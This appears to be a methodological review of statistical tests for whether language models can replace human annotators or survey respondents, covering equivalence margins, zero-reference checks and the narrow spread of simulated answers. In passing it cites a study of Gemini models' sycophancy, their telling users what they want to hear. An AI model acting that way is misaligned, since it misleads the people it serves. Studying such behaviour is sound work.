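Putting four labelled examples in the prompt often helped. When GPT-4o mini rated summaries in smaller samples with three annotators and 100 items, it beat none of the annotators without the examples in its prompt and 77% of them on average with the examples. A failure may therefore be due to the prompt as much as the model.

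Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority label is a perfect substitute, at least as good as every person on every item. Such a model could be very useful, but it would not behave like a person, because no individual always agrees with the majority. Passing this test is therefore evidence that a model produces good labels, but not that it labels as people do.

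### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each person to label a reasonable number of the same items. Crowdsourced data often don't meet this requirement, since a worker may label five texts and leave. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for such data. It requires at least three labels per item, which can come from any of the workers.

In each round, the test draws items at random with replacement and draws three human labels for each. It calculates alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and calculates alpha again. It then adds the margin to the change in alpha. After several hundred rounds (300 in the main experiments), the model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero. The test doesn't use the number of rounds as a sample size, so running more rounds cannot make a model pass by shrinking the standard error.

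The margin is 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) when the test uses three labels per item, so the model can increase the group's disagreement by up to 10%. The margin is 0.01 when human alpha is 0.9, 0.04 when it is 0.6 and 0.08 when it is 0.2. Nakamura and colleagues' rule about models "substantially below" people lacks a threshold of this kind. The margin is smaller for larger groups because replacing one label in ten has less effect than replacing one in three.

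Omar and colleagues' formulas also imply that a model that uses each label about as often as people do can pass if its disagreement with people is up to 15% greater than people's disagreement with one another. AltRA-Test is therefore close to an interchangeability test with a scaled margin, and like a margin based on τ, it becomes more lenient as people differ more.

This leniency is a problem when people barely agree. Replacing one person in a group of three with a random labeller would remove about two-thirds of the group's agreement. That loss is large if people's alpha is 0.6, but it is smaller than the margin if their alpha is below about 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but they passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues require a human alpha of at least 0.2, which guards against this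 and would exclude He and colleagues' fact-checks and, very narrowly, their film ratings. By contrast, models usually fail the Alternative Annotator Test when people's labels are noisy, because its margin is fixed.

Omar and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the correct labels and could make the model more or less accurate than people. With 200 items, AltRA-Test accepted 98% of the more accurate models and about 1% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. When the researchers compared tests at equal rates of accepting less accurate models, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models than either the Alternative Annotator Test or a one-sided version of He and colleagues' test. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test themselves, but it did best across all the kinds of labels and annotators they simulated.

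The tests on real data covered 18 models and 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 pairs of model and data set. With a standard prompt that asked the model to reason before answering, models passed in 71 of the 201 pairs, or 35%. With the best prompt for each pair, they passed in 95, or 47%.

The higher figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass. A researcher should instead choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another. Also, 39 of the 201 pairs involve data sets with a human alpha of 0.12 or less, where a pass means little.

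Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed at judging the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer seemed. People agreed very well about loneliness (alpha of 0.90), but replacing one of them with even the best model lowered alpha to 0.61 under the standard prompt. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of the 20 data sets with at least one prompt.

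One data set of images also had reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test had accepted the right models. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate labellers, although people agreed unusually well about these images, with an alpha of 0.88. Without reference labels, the test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with people.

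### Should an AI fail for agreeing too well?

Omar and colleagues chose a non-inferiority test so that models would not fail for improving agreement. Suppose people identify the correct label 70% of the time and guess the rest of the time, while a model identifies it 90% of the time. Three people would have an alpha of about 0.49, and replacing one of them with the model would raise it to about 0.58. This increase of 0.09 exceeds the margin of 0.05, so the model would fail an equivalence test because it is more accurate than the people.

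In their simulations, they kept the same data and margin but required the change in alpha to stay within the margin in both directions. The pass rate of models more accurate than people fell from 0.984 to 0.030.

The equivalence test correctly rejects these models, because they do differ from people. A fairer measure of its performance is how often it accepts a model that is exactly as accurate as people. With the margin widened slightly to 0.125 times human disagreement, it accepted 7% of such models with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. Showing equivalence therefore requires far more labels than showing non-inferiority.

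The choice between an equivalence test and a non-inferiority test depends on what the labels are for. Researchers who train or evaluate a classifier usually want one good label for each item, so they can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the model preserves the judgement that people share. Of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, 49 raised alpha above the human level, which is not a drawback for this purpose.

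Other researchers study the annotators, for example to find out how much people disagree about whether a joke is offensive. A model that always gives the majority's label would make opinion look more uniform than it is. These researchers should use an equivalence test to check whether the model can replace a person without raising or lowering the level of agreement. A model that fails the test doesn't necessarily label badly, since it may have failed by being more consistent than people.

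He and colleagues describe their test as checking whether a model can blend into a crowd of annotators, which is a question about equivalence. They also suggest that a model that passes could expand a set of labels at scale. A model that labelled more reliably than the crowd would suit that purpose, even though it would stand out.

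## What a passed test shows when the human effect is small or uncertain

Researchers who simulate an experiment usually want to estimate a treatment effect, and a model can match a small effect without responding to the treatment at all. The message described earlier raised people's average answer by 2 points and left the model's unchanged. If 1,000 people saw the message and another 1,000 did not, the standard error of the human effect would be 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.1 points. With enough model answers to make the model's sampling error negligible, the 90% interval for the model's effect minus the human effect runs from −3.8 to −0.2 points. The whole interval lies inside a 5-point margin, so the model passes.

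Shao and colleagues designed a check for this problem. They work out whether a "zero reference", a prediction that the treatment does nothing, would pass the same test. The check uses only the human data and the margin, so a researcher can do it before running any model.

### The zero reference and the rule for separating from it

Write b for the estimated human effect and SE(H) for its standard error. The zero reference misses the human estimate by |b|, and all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the human side. It therefore passes two one-sided tests when

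|b| + 1.645 × SE(H) < δ

A model that the message doesn't affect at all would pass exactly when the human effect's own 90% interval lies inside the margin. For this to happen, the margin must exceed the zero-reference threshold, which is the size of the human effect plus half the width of its interval. For a message with a human effect of 2 points and an interval of ±1.8 points, the threshold is 3.8 points. With any larger margin, a model that passes has an effect close to the human one, but the pass is no evidence that the message influenced the model's answers.

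For a simulation, write E for its effect minus the human effect and SE(E) for the standard error of that difference. The simulation separates from the zero reference when it passes and the zero reference fails:

|E| + 1.645 × SE(E) < δ ≤ |b| + 1.645 × SE(H)

If a stronger message raises people's answers by 6 points, again with 1,000 people in each condition, the zero-reference threshold rises to 7.8 points, so a prediction of no effect fails at a 5-point margin. A model that shows a 5-point effect, with 1,000 answers in each condition, has an error of 1 point and a standard error of 1.6. Its total is 3.6, so it passes and separates. A model that shows a 2-point effect has a total of 6.6 and fails.

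When the human and simulated data are independent, the difference between the two effects is at least as uncertain as the human effect alone. A simulation can therefore separate at some margin only if its error is smaller than the human effect. Sampling error aside, this excludes any model whose effect is in the wrong direction or at least twice the true effect.

Shao and colleagues also prove that no unresponsive simulation passes more often than the zero reference if the true human effect is inside the margin. A real model that ignores the treatment has the same expected error as the zero reference, but sampling error in its answers makes it less likely to pass.

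An unresponsive model can still separate by luck if the zero reference only just fails. In one of their examples, the margin is 0.20 standard deviations, and the human effect is 0.118 with a standard error of 0.05. This puts the zero-reference threshold just above 0.20. A model that ignores the treatment then needs only a little noise in the right direction to pass, and with the planned number of answers it would pass 43% of the time. At a margin of 0.185, the chance would be 5%. Researchers can and should also calculate this probability in advance, because a separation that luck would produce 43% of the time is very little evidence that a model responds to the treatment.

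A model that fails to separate from the zero reference may still be responsive. Suppose a study has a 5-point margin, with about 2,200 people and 5,000 simulated respondents in each condition, and the model's true effect equals the human one. By Shao and colleagues' calculations, the model would almost always pass. It would separate 95% of the time if the effect were 5 points, but less than 5% of the time if it were 2.5 points, because the zero reference would usually pass too.

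### The precision floor

The human data also limit how small a margin any simulation can meet. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference combines the simulation's standard error with the human one:

SE(E) = √(SE(sim)² + SE(H)²)

Adding simulated answers shrinks SE(sim) towards zero but leaves SE(H) unchanged. To pass, even a simulation that reproduced the human estimate exactly would need a margin larger than the precision floor, 1.645 × SE(H).

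If an experiment has n people in each of two conditions, the standard error of its effect is √(2/n) standard deviations. The floor is below the margin only when

n > 2 × (1.645/δ)²

That is about 540 people in each condition for a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, and 136 for a margin of 0.20. These sample sizes only make a pass possible. To give a model with exactly the human effect an 80% chance of passing, the human experiment would need about 1,700 people in each condition for the 0.10 margin and 430 for the 0.20 margin, even with unlimited simulated answers.

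The floor applies to average answers as well as effects. In the invented data set, the observed means of the six panels have a variance of 14, so the standard error of their average is √(14/6), or 1.53 points. With only six panels, the cutoff should come from the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.015 instead of 1.645 and a floor of about 3.1 points. The model is 2 points above the panels' average, so it would narrowly fail with a 5-point margin, no matter how many times it answered.

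Adding people to the same six panels could lower the floor to 2.9 points at best, while using twelve panels with the same spread would lower it to 1.9. A researcher who needs a margin below the floor has to collect more human data or pool comparable studies before a simulation can pass.

### The archive of 70 survey experiments

Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected. They used the 156 hypothesised contrasts (comparisons between two conditions) and a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. The table compares GPT-4's results with those expected from a simulation that ignores the treatments but is as randomly noisy as GPT-4's predictions.

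| | Zero reference passes | Zero reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasts | 72 | 84 | 156 |
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| Expected passes without any response | 59.8 | 1.6 | 61.4 |

GPT-4's 58 passes are therefore very weak evidence in its favor, since a simulation that ignored every treatment would be expected to pass about 61 times. GPT-4 also failed on 30 contrasts where a prediction of no effect would have passed. Exaggeration probably explains many of these failures, as Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects.

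The 16 separations are much better evidence of a response to the treatments, because an unresponsive simulation would be expected to separate on only 1.58 contrasts. The 95% interval for the excess is 5.9 to 24.0. GPT-4 evidently did respond, although it passed on fewer than a fifth of the contrasts where a pass could show this.

Of GPT-4's passes, 72% were on contrasts where the zero reference also passed. Even an ideal simulation would have some such passes, because many of the human effects are small. Shao and colleagues estimate the share at about 50% for a simulation that matched every human estimate except for noise at GPT-4's level, so 72% is high, but it should be compared with 50% rather than zero.

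Shao and colleagues shrank GPT-4's predicted effects for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments. This raised the number of passes from 58 to 76, of which 22 were separations. It also increased the reduction in mean squared error, compared with predicting zero, from 10% to 66%. A researcher who has human data from similar experiments could make the same correction.

With a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, the precision floor was at or above the margin for 63% of the contrasts, so no independent prediction could have passed the test on them. If a researcher picked the most favourable margin for each contrast after seeing the predictions, even an unresponsive simulation would be expected to separate on about 49 of the 156 contrasts, compared with 63 for GPT-4. This is another reason to fix the margin beforehand.

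Shao and colleagues describe this reanalysis as exploratory. They added it after seeing their main study's results and chose the margin for the archive retrospectively. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its pass rates are a poor guide to current models.

The reanalysis doesn't undo the original finding. A prediction of zero for every contrast cannot correlate with anything, so GPT-4's correlation of .81 with the human effects is evidence that its predictions varied with the treatments. Ashokkumar and colleagues report that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In a second archive, of 15 very large studies, correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A researcher choosing which of several messages to test on people may only need the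 model to rank their effects.

### Why agreement in significance is a weak score

Many comparisons measure how often a simulated effect and a human effect are both significant or both nonsignificant. In the archive, 93 of the 156 human results were nonsignificant, so the zero reference, which always predicts no effect, matches the human result 60% of the time. GPT-4 matched it on either 91 contrasts, two fewer than the zero reference, or 110, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the standard errors of its predictions.

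A dummy that called every effect significant would have matched the human results on the other 63 contrasts. One of these two dummies must always score at least 50%, and it can score far higher. If nine in ten of the human effects were significant, the dummy that called every effect significant would score 90%.

The score also depends on how many answers the researcher draws from the model, because more answers make smaller effects significant. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues of 156 psychology and management experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of main effects. That figure is much less impressive given that the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were nonsignificant in people, depending on the model.

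*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) shows how a count of agreements can hide a large difference between models. It compares Chiron, a model built to simulate people, with four general-purpose models. The four found 29 to 31 of the effects that were significant in people, while Chiron found 20. But where the human effect was nonsignificant, Chiron correctly found no effect 14 times, compared with 2 to 5 times for the others. Adding the two kinds of agreement gives 34 for Chiron and between 31 and 36 for each of the others, so the models look about equally good by this total.

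The paper attributes the extra significant results partly to a lack of variety in the simulated answers. Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, and dividing by a standard deviation that is too small makes the effect too large. Shao and colleagues avoid this by dividing both effects by the human standard deviation.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5

In their main study, Shao and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments about climate change. Andre and colleagues had told some of their 4,003 American respondents that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming, then measured everyone's intentions to express their own views in public. Geiger and colleagues had studied 3,361 people in 11 countries who believed in climate change. They gave participants the corresponding figure for their own country and measured whether they intended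 to discuss climate change.

Shao and colleagues wrote a persona for each respondent from the answers that person gave before the treatment. Sonnet then answered as that persona with and without the message, in separate sessions. The researchers registered the comparisons and a margin of 0.10 standard deviations before seeing any output.

The table shows the four results for intentions, in human standard deviations. The gradient is how much the effect changes with a person's earlier misjudgement of other people's views.

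| Target quantity | People | Sonnet | Zero-reference threshold | Sonnet's equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American study, average effect | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.053 | Passes |
| American study, gradient | −0.016 | −0.002 | 0.061 | Passes |
| 11-country study, average effect | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.080 | Passes |
| 11-country study, gradient | 0.036 | −0.032 | 0.085 | Fails |

All four thresholds are below 0.10, so a prediction of no effect would have passed all four tests, while Sonnet passed three. The human results were already public when Shao and colleagues registered the study, so they could have checked this before running the model.

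The passes are useful to someone worried about false alarms from simulated experiments. The registered question was whether Sonnet exaggerates the effects of such messages, as earlier models did. None of the four tests for this detected exaggeration, and the 95% intervals for the average effects ruled out an overestimate of more than 0.08 standard deviations.

Shao and colleagues had also registered a test of whether Sonnet responded to the message, which the zero reference must fail. The more people had underestimated other Americans' support, the more they should raise their estimate when they learn the true figure. Sonnet's personas did so in both experiments, with gradients of −0.162 and −0.096, compared with −0.182 and −0.081 in people. This is good evidence that Sonnet used the information in the message.

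However, the message raised people's beliefs about what others think and do by 0.351 standard deviations in the American study, and Sonnet's by only 0.065. The 90% interval for the difference, from −0.337 to −0.237, lies entirely outside the margin, so Sonnet's response was clearly too small. The gradient can still match because it measures only how much more some people move than others. Adding the same amount to everyone's change in the human sample would raise the average but leave the gradient the same.

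People's beliefs changed a good deal and their intentions hardly changed, while Sonnet's answers changed little on both measures. A campaign designer who saw only that the intention results matched might trust Sonnet to predict whether the message corrects misperceptions, and would then underestimate that effect about fivefold.

The result for beliefs is less secure than the registered tests. Shao and colleagues had planned only to describe it and decided to emphasise it after seeing it. They also added the zero-reference check after seeing the results, although its calculation uses only the human data and leaves little room for choice. Sonnet recognised the American experiment in all 20 calls that tested for this. But it never reproduced the published figure when asked without a persona, so simple recall is a less likely explanation for its answers.

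Li and Ji tested responsiveness more directly by removing or reversing the persuasive content of three climate messages while keeping their structure. When they reversed a message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points and its predicted effect on policy support by 3.7. Its predictions of behaviour made less sense, because removing the persuasive content raised the predicted effect on climate action by 3.5 points and reversing it lowered the effect by only 1.3. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a treatment on one outcome but not on another, so researchers need to test the outcome their claim is about.

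### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

Drug regulators have the same problem when a company compares a new drug with an established one. The FDA's guidance on choosing control groups says that two treatments also look similar if neither worked in the trial. A trial has assay sensitivity if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. In a simulated experiment, the human effect corresponds to the established drug, and the zero reference corresponds to a placebo.

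The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes how a company can include a placebo group to check directly whether the established drug beats placebo by about as much as in earlier trials. If giving patients a placebo would be unethical, the company has to argue from past trials that the established drug would have beaten a placebo this time too. Researchers who simulate an experiment rarely need that argument, because the human experiment usually has a control group and so provides its own estimate of the effect.

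Under FDA's guidance, the margin also cannot be larger than the smallest effect that the established drug would reliably have over placebo, because otherwise a drug with no effect could pass. For simulations, a researcher could follow this rule by keeping the margin below the lower end of the human effect's 95% interval. The zero reference would then always fail. But the margin also has to exceed the precision floor, and both conditions can hold only if the human effect is more than about 3.6 times its standard error.

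Shao and colleagues' exploratory second study just misses that requirement. It simulated an experiment in which five-person groups, some with an AI facilitator, had to pool facts to make a decision. In the human groups, the facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9 out of 30, with a standard error of 0.81. The lower end of the 95% interval is 1.31 facts and the precision floor is 1.33, so no margin meets both conditions.

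Sonnet's groups mentioned only 1.02 more facts with the facilitator. Sonnet would separate from the zero reference with a margin between 3.28 and 4.23 facts. Any margin in that range is larger than the human effect, so separation would confirm the direction of Sonnet's effect without showing that its size was right. Sonnet could hardly have matched the size of the human effect anyway, because its groups mentioned 27.24 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, which left room for an increase of only 2.76.

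Measurement errors can also distort a simulated effect, even if they nearly cancel out overall. GPT-4o counted the facts in these discussions, and a research assistant checked some of its counts. In five groups simulated by another model, Mistral, the research assistant's counts were on average 0.20 facts lower than GPT-4o's. But they were 0.67 lower without the facilitator and 0.50 higher with it, so using them changes the estimated effect by 1.17 facts. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but researchers should check automatic measures separately for each condition.

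No one appears to have published a reply to Shao and colleagues. A likely objection is that the check is unfair to models that correctly predict no effect, since many treatments do nothing. Shao and colleagues accept that experiments with effects near zero are useful for testing claims about negligible effects. An agency deciding whether to drop a message would benefit from a model that correctly predicted that the message would fail. But the agency would also need to know that the model would have predicted an effect if there had been one, which requires some experiments in which the zero reference fails.

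### Repeated answers from one model

All these calculations need a standard error for the simulated effect, and researchers usually get one by treating each model answer as a separate respondent. Yang's formula for testing simulated experiments does this by dividing the variance of the model's answers by their number, which can make the standard error far too small.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a model's repeated answers are not independent in the way that different people's answers are, because they all come from the same training and internal parameters. If a researcher sends the model the same prompt many times in fresh sessions, the answers may still be independent draws from what that model produces in reply to that prompt. The paper adds that a model is neither an individual whose answers a researcher can simply average nor a population of separate individuals.

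*The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives an unusually candid example. It tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and collected 8,830 responses. But only 350 prompts produced them, each used with several models and settings, and responses to the same prompt resembled one another. The intraclass correlation, which measures this resemblance from 0 to 1, was 0.171. With about 25 responses to each prompt, the variance of an average is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of

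1 + (25.2 − 1) × 0.171 ≈ 5.15

The 8,830 responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the reported confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects still held in an analysis that accounted for the repeated prompts.

Suppose the model's 400 answers in the invented data set came from 20 personas that each answered 20 times. With the same intraclass correlation, they would carry only as much information as about 94 independent answers. The standard error of the model's mean would rise from 1.25 to 2.6 points, and the 90% interval for its 3-point gap from the panel that averaged 54 would widen from (0.1, 5.9) to about (−1.7, 7.7). Asking each persona 200 times would raise the effective number only to about 114, so the researcher would need more personas.

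A confidence interval that is too narrow makes an equivalence test too easy to pass and makes trivial differences look significant. The right standard error depends on the claim. Repeated answers work well if the claim is only about how one version of a model answers one fixed prompt. For a claim about simulated respondents in general, the standard error has to include variation between personas, and a claim about language models in general requires data from several models.

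Even several models may not count as independent, because they can make the same mistakes. *Wrong Together* (2026) studies these shared errors in six models from four families, using 60 survey questions in 12 countries. It accounts for sampling error in both the human and simulated answers, and groups the results by question because answers to the same question are related. The median standard error was about 2.5 percentage points for the simulated percentages and 1.6 for the human ones. Drawing more answers from the models would reduce the simulated sampling error, but not an error that all six models share.

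## Matching averages while differing in spread, subgroups and sensitivity to wording

Suppose the language model in the invented data set had averaged 54, the same as one of the human panels, but its 400 answers had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 25. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(25²/400 + 8²/400), or about 1.3 points. The 90% interval runs from −2.2 to 2.2, so the model passes two one-sided tests with a 5-point margin. Its narrow spread makes passing more likely. With 400 answers from each, this model would pass 97% of the time, compared with 76% for a model that matched people's spread as well as their mean.

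A test on the spreads gives the opposite verdict. The natural target quantity is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 8/25 = 0.32. If answers follow a bell curve, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of about

√(1/(2 × 400) + 1/(2 × 400)) = 0.05

which gives a 90% interval of 0.29 to 0.35 for the ratio. With a margin of 0.8 to 1.25, the same limits that regulators use for generic drugs, the whole interval lies outside. The data therefore show that the model's answers are too narrow by more than the margin.

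The model's narrow spread affects other quantities too. If answers follow a bell curve, about 17% of people would answer below 30, compared with about 0.14% of the model's answers. About 56% of people would answer above the midpoint of 50, compared with 69% for the model, so a poll reporting the percentage in favour would be 13 points out even though the averages agree. Using the model to plan an experiment would cause a worse error, because detecting a 2-point effect with 80% power takes about 2,450 people in each condition, and a calculation based on the model's spread would give only 250.

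### Testing whether spreads are equivalent

The formula above can mislead when answers don't follow a bell curve, and survey answers often pile up at the ends or the middle of a scale. Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2010), in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances*, note that many tests of spread assume a bell curve and that Levene's test, from 1960, is robust when that assumption fails. Levene's test replaces each answer with its distance from the centre of its own group and then compares the average distances. In the example, people's answers lie 19.9 points from their median on average, and the model's lie 6.4 points from theirs. Because these averages are means, two one-sided tests can assess whether they are equivalent.

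Researchers usually run Levene's test to look for a difference in spread, and take a nonsignificant result to mean that the spreads are equal. Mara and Cribbie (2017), in *Equivalence of Population Variances*, object to this for the same reasons that apply to means, and turned the test into an equivalence test. The version that did best in their simulations measures distances from the median and doesn't assume that those distances vary equally in each group. They cite Stefan Wellek's rule of thumb that differences of up to 10% are very small and differences above 20% matter in practice, but advise researchers to choose a margin for each study. Researchers could base that margin on the standard deviations of several human panels, though it would need a minimum, as a margin based on τ does.

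### How narrow are simulated answers?

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites 2024 work by Bisbee and colleagues as showing that simulated survey answers can misrepresent variation in the population and within subgroups. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reviewing the same literature, adds that simulated samples can match human averages and still give different results in a regression, the standard method for relating answers to characteristics such as age or income.

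In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how much less models' answers varied than people's in four public data sets. They used predictions from models that earlier researchers had built to stand in for particular people. For each question, they divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers.

| Data set | Model | Median ratio of spreads | Share of differences between people explained |
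|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies on an existing panel | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a long survey of 2,058 people | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, a collection of experiments | A small model trained on human answers | 0.49 | 1.8% |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 10.8% |

In three of the four comparisons, the model's responses varied too little compared with people's. The other was a very good match, though it rests on four attitude questions and comes from the oldest model in the table.

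Part of the narrowing may come from how researchers used the models. In at least two of the data sets, the models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer for each persona. Such best guesses are reasonable forecasts of individuals but a poor sample of a population, because they vary less than the people do. A regression on the records behind the GPT-4.1 personas explained 9% of the differences between people, and the best possible guesses from that much information would have only 30% of the human spread.

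The model's answers also differ from people's in shape, so stretching them around their mean would not fully correct them. Ahn and colleagues found that, across questions, the skewness (lopsidedness) of GPT-4.1's answers correlated at only 0.40 with that of people's answers. When they rescaled the human answers to the model's mean and spread, the skewness still correlated at 0.75 with that of the original human answers.

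Training a model on human answers can widen the spread of its answers but move its averages further from the human ones. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the panel's earlier answers had 93% of the human spread, up from 63%, but its average distance from the human mean on each question grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. Which version seems closer to people therefore depends on whether a researcher tests spreads or means.

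Other training has worked better. Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, asked several models what AI means to them and compared the replies with about 1,000 from an American survey panel. The models' replies were about as readable as people's but differed in length and variety of vocabulary. Training the now obsolete GPT-3.5 on 100 human replies brought it closer to people in both respects. Giving a model more information about each person also helps. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated attitudes to retirement, and agents given a person's other survey answers produced more distinct sets of answers than agents given only demographic details. More distinct answers are not necessarily more accurate, however, and none of these comparisons tested the match against an equivalence margin.

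Ahn and colleagues found that 35 of 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents checked only averages. They acknowledge that checking averages is enough for someone who only wants an average.

### Subgroups and individuals

An overall average can also hide errors about groups. Suppose a human panel is split evenly between a group that averages 49 and a group that averages 59. A model that gives both groups an average of 54 matches the overall mean but erases the difference. A model that gives them averages of 44 and 64 also matches the overall mean, but doubles the difference.

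*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which simulated samples flattened or caricatured groups. It also cites Meister and colleagues (2025), who found that models describe a group's distribution of answers better than they simulate it. Asking a model what share of a group would choose each option may therefore work better than asking it to play the group's members one at a time.

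To test a subgroup difference, the researcher compares the gap between groups in the model's answers with the gap in people's. This involves four averages, each from half the sample, so it takes four times as much data as comparing two overall means. With a standard deviation of 25 within each group and a 5-point margin, testing a perfect model with 80% power requires about 1,700 answers from the model and as many from people. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the sample, the number rises to about 4,800 each, and few studies are that large.

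Even if every subgroup matched, the model could be wrong about individuals. Ahn and colleagues note that shuffling a model's answers among the respondents leaves each question's mean and spread unchanged. They therefore subtracted the human average for each question and checked how well the models predicted what was left. The last column of the table above shows the results. People are not perfectly consistent either. When the Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation between them persisted. GPT-4.1-mini predicted about a tenth of that persistent variation. In all four data sets, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model.

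Newer models explained no more of the differences between people. In the studies where GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of those differences, four alternatives, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4%.

Models can also produce the wrong correlations between answers to different questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites Shi and Haupt (2026), who found that simulated philosophers' views were more strongly correlated across questions than real philosophers' views.

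### Rewordings that change people's answers

A model that matches people on one version of a question may not match them on another. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had earlier agreed closely with people and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. For example, they changed "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" to end in "shave him".

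Each of 374 people recruited through Prolific rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, assigned at random, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change after rewording |
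|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

After rewording, people's rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Llama and Centaur reacted more to rewording than the other two models. Their correlations between original and reworded ratings were not significantly higher than people's after correction for multiple tests, but their agreement with people still fell significantly.

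The correlations of .99 also overstate how closely the models matched people on the original scenarios. In the published averages, GPT-4o-mini's rating is more extreme than people's on 29 of the 30 scenarios, by about 0.9 points on average. On the reworded scenarios, the average difference from people's ratings is about 2.8 points.

This is a useful test because a prediction of no change would clearly fail it. But all four models are old, and larger recent ones may be sensitive to the changed words. The ten repetitions used the same prompt with no personas, so the tiny standard deviations that Schröder and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini are weak evidence of the spread of simulated respondents.

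Models can also be too sensitive to wording. *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that they react to changes of wording that don't affect people's answers, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* cites Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that the order and labels of the answer options affect models' answers. A researcher should therefore test some rewordings that change people's answers and some that don't. In both cases, the change in the model's average answer has to be within a margin of the change in the human average.

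### Equivalence of whole distributions

A researcher can measure the distance between the two distributions of answers instead of testing the mean and spread separately. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes two common distances. The Wasserstein distance, which suits ordered scales, is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, so moving an answer from 20 to 80 counts for more than moving it from 20 to 30. Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change, however far they move, so it also works for unordered options such as political parties.

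In the invented data set, the panels have the same shape and differ only in their means, so the Wasserstein distance between two of them is the gap between their means, at most 10 points. The model with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 8 is 13.6 points from the panel with the same mean. That is more than the distance between any two human panels, and more than the 9.8-point margin derived earlier for comparing a model with a single panel. The model looks even worse by total variation, because half of its answers would have to change to match that panel, compared with 16% for the two most distant panels.

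A distance can't be negative, so the test is one-sided. The model passes if an upper confidence limit for the distance is below the margin.

Sampling error complicates this because it always inflates estimated distances. Two samples of 400 from the same source would typically be about 2 points apart by the Wasserstein distance, and two samples of 40 about 7 points apart. A margin taken from the raw distances between small human panels would therefore be much too wide. As with τ, the researcher has to remove the part due to sampling error first.

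Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, developed tests of this kind for a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. This distance is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages across many functions of the answers. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. One version of the test assumes that the estimated distance is normally distributed. This assumption becomes inaccurate as the true distance approaches zero, so when the margin is small, the test can pass too many distributions that should fail.

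In Liu and Gandy's second version, the true distance can't exceed the observed distance plus the distance of each sample from its own population. The test uses resampling to estimate how large those two sample-to-population distances could be, adds them to the observed distance, and declares equivalence if the total is below the margin. This controls false positives better but has less power. Liu and Gandy also suggest setting the margin to the smallest distance at which the test would reach a chosen power. That would give small studies wide margins, which is Kruschke's objection to similar rules, so distances between human panels are a better basis for the margin.

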